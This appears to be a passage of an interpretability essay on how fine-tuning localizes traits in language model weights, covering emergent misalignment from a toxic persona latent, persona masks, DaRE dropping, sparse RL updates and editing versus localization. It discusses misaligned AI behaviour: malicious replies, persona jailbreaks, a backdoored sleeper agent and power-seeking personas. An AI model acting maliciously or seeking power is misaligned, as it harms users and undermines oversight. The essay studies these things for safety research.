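If a feature already present in the base model is the main cause of emergent misalignment, the realizer of the malicious trait could be that feature, the change that activates it, or the two together.

The toxic persona latent can't realize the malicious trait by itself, because the original GPT-4o already had the latent but didn't answer ordinary questions maliciously. When active, the latent realizes at most the temporary state a model is in while it answers as a villain. A persona jailbreak apparently puts the original GPT-4o in a similar state for the length of a conversation, without giving it a lasting malicious trait.

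The weight change from fine-tuning doesn't produce the malicious replies by itself. If fine-tuning only connected ordinary questions to the toxic persona, the change would be a trigger, much like Perin and colleagues' training-free edit, and the base model's weights would supply the content of the replies.

The best candidate is therefore the combination of the new connection, the old feature, and the later layers that turn the feature into malicious replies. We can leave out the weights needed to write English because they contribute to every reply, while the toxic persona contributes specifically to malicious ones.

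If fine-tuning instead created a new feature, the difference between the models could include most of the mechanism that produces the trait. If it removed something that suppressed the trait, almost all of that mechanism would already have been in the base model.

The combined account also predicts that GPT-4o's activations should change in much the same way when a jailbreak prompt gets malicious answers from the original model as when an ordinary question gets them from the fine-tuned version. Researchers could check this by comparing the two changes, with harmless role-play as a control. If the changes had little in common, fine-tuning would probably have added something that the original model did not have.

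## How widely a trait change is spread through a model

The combination of a new connection, an old feature and the later layers that act on it might occupy a small corner of the network or most of it. Researchers call a change "distributed" when they can't confine it to one place, but the word can refer to a spread over

- individual weights, meaning how many of the stored numbers training altered;
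- layers and modules, meaning how many of the network's blocks contain altered weights;
- directions, meaning how many dimensions of activation space the change takes up;
- latents, meaning how many units of a sparse dictionary it takes to describe the change;
- token positions, meaning at how many places in a text the activations differ.

A change can be narrow in one of these senses and wide in another.

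### Counting weights and counting dimensions

In a rank-one change to a weight matrix, such as Perin and colleagues' training-free edit, each entry is the product of one number from each of two lists. Such a change can alter all 16.8 million entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, although the two lists together contain only 8,192 numbers.

A change can also have high rank while altering few entries. Adding 1 to every entry on the matrix's diagonal alters only 4,096 entries, about 0.02% of the total, but the change has the highest possible rank because it affects the output for every input direction.

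The number of altered entries also depends on the coordinates. If every entry of a 2 by 2 matrix rises by 1, the change adds (x + y, x + y) to the output for an input (x, y). When inputs and outputs are both described by the coordinates s = (x + y)/√2 and d = (x − y)/√2, the same change adds (2s, 0), so its matrix has a 2 in one corner and zeros everywhere else. The number of altered entries falls from four to one, although the change has the same effect. Its rank is 1 in both descriptions.

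Some coordinates inside a language model are arbitrary. In each layer's attention block, which moves information between tokens, a "value" matrix produces vectors that only the "output" matrix takes as input. If we rotate these vectors and make the output matrix undo the rotation, the model computes the same function with different weights.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) altered the weights of one layer of a Qwen model before reinforcement learning, without changing the function the model computed. In another layer they also reordered the attention heads. They then compared which weights training changed in this model and in the unaltered one. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high elsewhere. They conclude that the structure of the pretrained model steers training towards particular weights. The experiment also shows that a map of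 changed weights partly reflects which of many equivalent sets of weights the model started with.

A map of weights can still be meaningful in the feed-forward block. A nonlinear step there acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change what the model computes.

### Layers, latents and tokens

Since the residual stream carries early changes forward, a spread over layers in the activations doesn't imply a spread over layers in the weights.

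The number of latents needed to describe a change depends on the dictionary, just as the number of altered entries depends on the coordinates. Suppose fine-tuning adds (0.6, 0.8) to the activations. A dictionary with the latents (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs both to describe this change, while one with a latent along (0.6, 0.8) needs only that latent. The change lies along a single direction in both cases, but it could appear on every token of a conversation or only on the template tokens before a reply.

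Two earlier results could be mistaken for measurements of spread. The 4 to 19 components that Lu and colleagues found describe how hundreds of roles differ, not how many directions one acquired trait takes up. Broad post-training leaves weak traces on average, but the underlying changes may be large and vary with the text.

### Building a personality subnetwork

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, try to isolate a persona in the weights by deleting most of the others. They don't train the model. For each persona, they

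1. run the model on a small set of texts that express the persona, and record the average size of each input to each weight matrix;
2. score each weight by multiplying its size by the average size of its input;
3. keep the highest-scoring weights for each output of the matrix and set the rest to zero.

The list of weights to keep is called a mask. Suppose one output has the weights (0.5, −2, 0.8, 0.1), and the average inputs on introverted text are (4, 0.5, 1, 3). The scores are 2, 1, 0.8 and 0.3, so a mask that keeps half the weights keeps the first two. If the average inputs on extraverted text are (1, 0.5, 3, 3), the scores are 0.5, 1, 2.4 and 0.3, and the mask keeps the second and third.

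The weights are the same in both cases, so the masks differ only because the average inputs differ. The texts affect which of the 16.8 million weights in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix survive only through 4,096 averages, so they contribute little of the information in the mask.

Ye and colleagues call this basic method Wanda, after an existing technique for shrinking networks. A second method, Sparse, also accounts for the variance of the inputs. Both have a contrastive version for opposed personas, which favours weights whose inputs differ most between the two personas and assigns each selected weight to only one of them.

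### What the masks do to traits

Ye and colleagues tested masks for the 16 Myers-Briggs types, which combine four either-or preferences such as introversion or extraversion. They acknowledge that the Myers-Briggs questionnaire is not a validated psychological test. Wanda did best when it removed 40% of the weights in each layer, with a success rate of 68.75%, which would be 11 of the 16 types. When it removed 60%, its success rate fell to 43.75%, or 7 types. Sparse did best at 60%, with a success rate of 75%.

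The mask for an introverted, intuitive, feeling and perceiving type (INFP) changed the introversion score minus the extraversion score from −2 to +9, and perceiving minus judging from −3 to +5. But the masks didn't always strengthen the intended preference, although Ye and colleagues say they did. The masks for ENFJ and INTJ, both intuitive types, lowered intuition minus sensing from +4 to +1 and +3 respectively.

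They also measured how often a model chose the response that fitted a power-seeking or wealth-seeking persona. The results for Llama 2 13B were:

| Method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Persona described in the prompt | 41.0% | 44.0% |
| Relevant examples added to the prompt | 45.5% | 50.5% |
| Sparse mask | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| Contrastive Sparse mask | 56.5% | 64.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 64.0% | 71.0% |

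The masks did better than both kinds of prompting but worse than fine-tuning. The effect on power-seeking was modest, since guessing between two responses would score 50%. The prompted model scored below that, so it is a weak baseline.

In a role-playing test, a Sparse mask raised accuracy for *Friends* characters from 18.37% to 41.84%. The prompting baseline for this test has identical scores for two Llama models on all five works of fiction, so at least one set of scores is probably a mistake.

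Sparse masks seemed to do little harm to Llama 3 8B's performance on two general tests. Its score fell from 37.8% to 36.2% on MMLU and from 67.5% to 65.3% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations. Ye and colleagues put the largest loss at 1.6%, but the HellaSwag score fell by 2.2 points. MMLU questions have four options, so the unmasked model was only about 13 points above guessing and had limited room to get worse. Lambert warns that removing so many connections could harm fluency, factual recall or reasoning in ways that coarse benchmarks don't reveal.

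### Overlap between masks

The masks for opposite Myers-Briggs preferences hardly differed, though they should have if each persona had its own place in the network. The average difference was 1.34% between introversion and extraversion and 0.75% between intuition and sensing. The differences were slightly larger in the feed-forward blocks than in attention. Pairs whose masks differed less were also harder to tell apart in the model's answers.

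Ye and colleagues report the Jaccard overlap between the masks for power-seeking and wealth-seeking, the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. In the example with four weights, the two masks share one weight out of three, so the overlap is 1/3. The measured overlaps were 0.40 for Wanda, 0.24 for Sparse, and 0.18 and 0.16 for their contrastive versions.

These numbers need a baseline. According to a formula that Zhu and colleagues use, two random masks that keep shares p and q of the weights have an expected overlap of

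pq / (p + q − pq)

If two random masks each keep 40% of entries, their expected overlap (intersection over union) is 0.16/0.64 = 0.25. At that setting, Wanda's masks overlap more than chance would predict, while the Sparse masks overlap about as much as random ones. The contrastive figures are lower partly because the method's own rule forces the masks to differ.

The two sets of figures are also hard to reconcile. If two masks each keep 40% of the weights and differ at 1.34% of all positions, their Jaccard overlap is about 0.97. Introversion and extraversion are unlikely to share nearly all their weights while the related goals of power and wealth share far fewer, so the difference probably comes from the settings or from how Ye and colleagues measured overlap.

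### Whether a mask shows where a persona is

A mask shows that the weights it keeps, in their existing arrangement, are enough to produce the persona. Most of these weights handle general tasks such as producing grammatical sentences, and a mask for the opposite persona may keep nearly all the same weights. The whole subnetwork is therefore a poor candidate for the persona's location.

The persona may also appear because the mask deleted something that suppressed it, as in the earlier example of the deleted inhibitor. If the mask removes whatever suppressed introverted answers, the model becomes introverted, but the component that produces those answers was already there and may also remain in the mask for extraversion. Lambert explains the method in much this way, as removing neurons that push the model towards other personalities. If the persona appears for this reason, the mask is better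 evidence of what suppressed it than of what produces it.

Removing most of a network's connections could shift its questionnaire answers for reasons unrelated to personality. Ye and colleagues don't compare their masks with random masks or with masks built from neutral text. Masks from neutral text would be especially informative, because Wanda is normally used to compress a model without changing its character.

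Their best evidence about location comes from restoring parts of the network. They applied the INFP mask to Llama 3 8B, which normally answers as an ENFJ, and then restored the deleted weights in one matrix at a time. For most attention matrices, this changed little. Restoring one feed-forward matrix in an early layer changed the perceiving-to-judging score from 15–4 to 6–13, and restoring another in a later layer changed it to 9–10.

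So the deletions in these matrices contributed to the perceiving answers, which the mask alone could not show. But restoring the early matrix also changed the split between feeling and thinking answers from 17–3 to 11–9. Because INFP and ENFJ are both feeling types, this change can't be a return from one type to the other. It may reflect a weaker preference for feeling in the unmasked model, or a more general disturbance.

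The masks work on both base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 13B, which fits the evidence that models can already express many personas before assistant training. But they don't show where training introduced a trait, because they select from all the weights of a single model. For an acquired trait, the natural equivalent is to mask the task vector and leave the reference weights unmasked.

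### Dropping fine-tuning changes at random

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, applied such masks to task vectors for instruction-following, mathematics and code. Their drop-and-rescale method, DaRE, drops a share p of the changes and divides the rest by 1 − p. They could drop 90% of the changes without much loss of performance, and 99% in a model with 70 billion weights. Sun and colleagues later used DaRE to combine personality vectors.

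The rescaling preserves the average effect. If p is 0.9, each change has a one in ten chance of surviving and becomes ten times as large if it does, so its expected contribution stays the same. The actual total varies around that value. For n equal contributions in the same direction, the typical relative error is

√(p / ((1 − p)n))

With p = 0.9, the error is about 5% of the total when there are 4,096 contributions, but 150% when there are only four. Random dropping therefore works best when many weights each contribute a little, as they can in a large matrix. If the contributions partly cancel, the error is larger relative to the total.

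The method has limits that fit this explanation. Yu and colleagues found that dropping 30% or 40% of the changes without rescaling noticeably reduced performance. The method also worked only while the changes were small, usually within 0.002, and failed after continued pretraining, when the changes reached about 0.03. Dropping just 10% of the fine-tuned weights themselves, not the changes, was catastrophic for performance. Ye and colleagues could remove far more because they chose which weights to keep.

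If almost any random tenth of the changes is enough to preserve the ability, then ten separate tenths with no weights in common could each be enough, so none of them can be the only place where the ability is located. Each tenth is a different sample that estimates the same total. The individual changes are redundant, but their combined effect may be a single thing that the ability depends on.

Yu and colleagues measured task performance, not traits. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that personality vectors have some of the same redundancy, since deleting half of each vector's changes slightly improved control over five traits at once. They didn't find out how much of a single personality vector they could delete before the trait disappeared.

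### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Comparing a model's weights before and after training shows how many changed, while random dropping shows how many of those changes the model needs. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, in which it includes preference fine-tuning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were effectively unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning.

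In this case, few weights changed, but nearly all layers and matrices changed to a similar degree, apart from the small normalization layers. The changes had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, so they spanned nearly all the available dimensions.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training with every weight outside the changed subnetwork frozen. For one preference-trained model, 94% of the final weights matched those from full training to within 0.00001, and all matched to within 0.0001. The new model did as well or better on the tasks they tested. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with the 37% expected by chance.

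The share of weights that changed depended more on the kind of data than on the choice between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Supervised training on a model's own successful replies left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only 7.7% unchanged. Many trait experiments train on prepared dialogues in an unfamiliar voice, so they probably change most of the weights.

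#### The effect of rounding

The number of weights that appear unchanged depends on the format used to store them. Most of these models use bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, so small changes to large weights are lost in rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that the stored values of about 99% of the weights stayed the same after each training step, although about 99% of the weights received a nonzero training signal.

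A weight of size w must change by roughly w/256 before its stored value changes. For a weight of 0.01, that is about 0.00004. A typical step at the learning rate used is about 0.000003, so it takes around 13 steps in the same direction to change the stored value. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which the small steps accumulate.

Mukherjee and colleagues' fixed tolerance can also miss changes to small weights. It would treat a weight that grew by 5%, from 0.0001 to 0.000105, as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues adjusted the tolerance to the size of each weight and found that 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning. Most of this apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, and they cite another study in which it mostly disappeared with more precise storage.

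The number of weights that differ after rounding is still relevant to where a trait is. If developers release a model in bfloat16, the rounded weights produce its behaviour, and a weight that is the same in both models can't be part of the difference between them. But a low count doesn't show that training needed to change only a few weights.

Rounding can also raise the rank of a change. The matrix with rows (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.36) has rank one, since the second row is 0.6 times the first. Rounding its entries to whole numbers gives a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), which has rank two. Rank also counts every dimension equally, however small the change along it. So a change can have nearly full rank even if most of its effect is along a few directions.

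#### Where the changes fall

Zhu and colleagues found that training changed weights in consistent places across five models that shared a starting point but were trained with different data and methods. In one layer, the sets of changed weights had a Jaccard overlap of 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 by chance. Training tended not to change the weights that contribute most to a matrix's main directions. It tended to change small weights, partly because a small update is enough to change their stored values.

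*Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that changes are spread less evenly over layers than Mukherjee and colleagues found, with most in the intermediate layers. It also finds that different models trained by reinforcement learning don't change in similar directions. This is compatible with the overlap in which weights change, because changes to the same weights can point in different directions. For example, the changes (0.2, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.2) to the same two weights are perpendicular. Knowing which weights changed therefore isn't enough to tell whether two models learned the same thing.

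The studies differ in whether they measured character at all:

| Study | Result on spread | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Masks that remove 40% or 60% of all weights can change the persona | Traits, by questionnaire and choice of response |
| Yu and colleagues | Models can lose 90% or more of their fine-tuning changes | Tasks only |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | 68.5–96% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning | Tasks only |
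| Zhu and colleagues | 36–92% unchanged, depending on the model | Tasks only |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | About 99% unchanged at each step | Tasks only |
| *Sparsity Curse* | Most changes in intermediate layers | Tasks only |

Mukherjee and colleagues found that preference fine-tuning left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-weight version of Tülu 3 and 95.2% in the 70-billion-weight version. Lambert credits this stage of training with much of an assistant's manner, so a noticeable change of manner may need few changes to the stored weights. Confirming this would require measuring the model's manner before and after preference fine-tuning.

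### Small edits and hidden causes

Perin and colleagues' edits, and the single-matrix changes Noël used to control sycophancy, show that a small change can be enough to produce or suppress a trait, but we can't infer from them how widely training spreads its changes. For example, if a trait appears when a certain sum of weights rises by 1, an editor can produce it by raising one weight by 1, while training might produce it by raising a hundred weights by 0.01 each.

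Zhu and colleagues cite a report that, in reinforcement learning, adapters restricted to rank-one changes can match the performance of full training. Yet full training itself produces changes of nearly full rank. Measuring how much full training changed a model therefore requires comparing its weights before and after training, because adapter results show only how small a change can be enough.

A part can matter even if the trait survives its removal, because another part may take over. Suppose part A normally produces the trait at strength 6, while part B is inactive but produces it at the same strength if A fails. Removing A alone changes nothing, even though A produced all of the trait. Removing B alone also changes nothing, and the trait disappears only when both are gone. The sleeper agent that kept repeating its hateful sentence until Bricken and colleagues silenced ten or more latents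 may be a real example.

If part B of a model takes over producing a trait when part A is removed, removing parts in pairs would find both, but the number of tests grows quickly. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with seven large matrices each, which makes 224 matrices and 24,976 pairs. Three-way backups would require far more tests. Removing A while holding B at the activation it has when A is working takes less computation. If the trait then disappears, A normally produces it and B is a backup.

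### Locating a behaviour and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that locating factual knowledge in a model was a poor guide to where to edit it. To locate a fact, researchers disrupt the input, restore the normal activations at one place at a time, and check whether the model recovers the fact.

Many earlier studies had treated a successful edit as confirmation that they had found the right place. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* objects that such an edit, taken alone, doesn't show that

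- edits work better where the localization is stronger;
- editing that component is necessary for the change in behaviour;
- it is the best component to edit.

The residual stream helps explain why the layers where an edit works can differ from the layers that carry the relevant information. If a layer near the end needs an extra (0, 1) in its input to produce the behaviour, an edit to layer 4, 10 or 19 could supply it, provided the layers in between leave it unchanged. A successful edit at layer 10 then shows that changes there can affect the mechanism, but doesn't show that layer 10 contains it. Conversely, a layer may carry the relevant information on every prompt and still be hard to edit without damaging something else.

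The original result concerns facts such as where a landmark is, and traits may behave differently, but the objection applies to any inference from control to location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines the converse question of whether a successful edit is evidence about location at all. Answering it for a trait requires comparing the chosen edit with edits elsewhere, such as equally small ones optimized at randomly chosen places. If any of those work as well, the success of the chosen edit is weak evidence that the trait is there. If only a few places work, and restoring their reference weights in the fine-tuned model also removes the trait, the evidence that the trait is located in those places is much stronger.

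### Spread and the claim of a single realizer

A realizer doesn't have to be small or in one place. The unlocked state of Lewis's bicycle lock is a single state, although it consists of several discs being aligned. Similarly, thousands of weights may each contribute a little to one push along one direction. A trait change spread over many weights can therefore still have a single realizer, especially if a change of coordinates reduces the spread.

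A trait change can be spread over several layers and still have a single realizer if the layers perform successive steps of one process, such as recognizing a request for agreement, choosing an accommodating reply and wording it. There can also be a single realizer when a direction is active at many tokens, or when a dictionary divides it among several latents. Even several directions can belong to one realizer if they work only in combination.

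The claim is harder to defend if a trait has separate mechanisms for separate situations. A model could agree with users' opinions through one mechanism and do them favours through another, and a questionnaire would combine the two into one agreeableness score. Each mechanism would then underlie a narrower disposition, and "agreeableness" would name the collection. The separate refusal latents in Gemma make this kind of split plausible for caution.

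Redundancy is a problem when each of two mechanisms could fill the whole role in the same situations. Similarly, if two sets of culprits fit Lewis's detective story, the names in it don't refer to anyone in particular. An inactive backup is less of a problem, because only one mechanism normally fills the role. When both are active, one could call the pair the realizer, but neither mechanism is then necessary.

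A trait might instead depend on most of the network, including the parts that every reply uses. It might still have a single realizer, but identifying that realizer would tell us little more than that the model as a whole has the trait.

Grading the trait separately in each situation would help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a model scores 5 both for agreeing with opinions and for granting favours. If removing part A lowers only the first score and removing part B lowers only the second, the model probably has two mechanisms. If removing either part lowers both scores, A and B more likely belong to one mechanism. If neither removal has an effect but removing both does, at least one part can compensate for the loss of the other. A single overall score can't distinguish the first two cases, because removing A would lower it in both.
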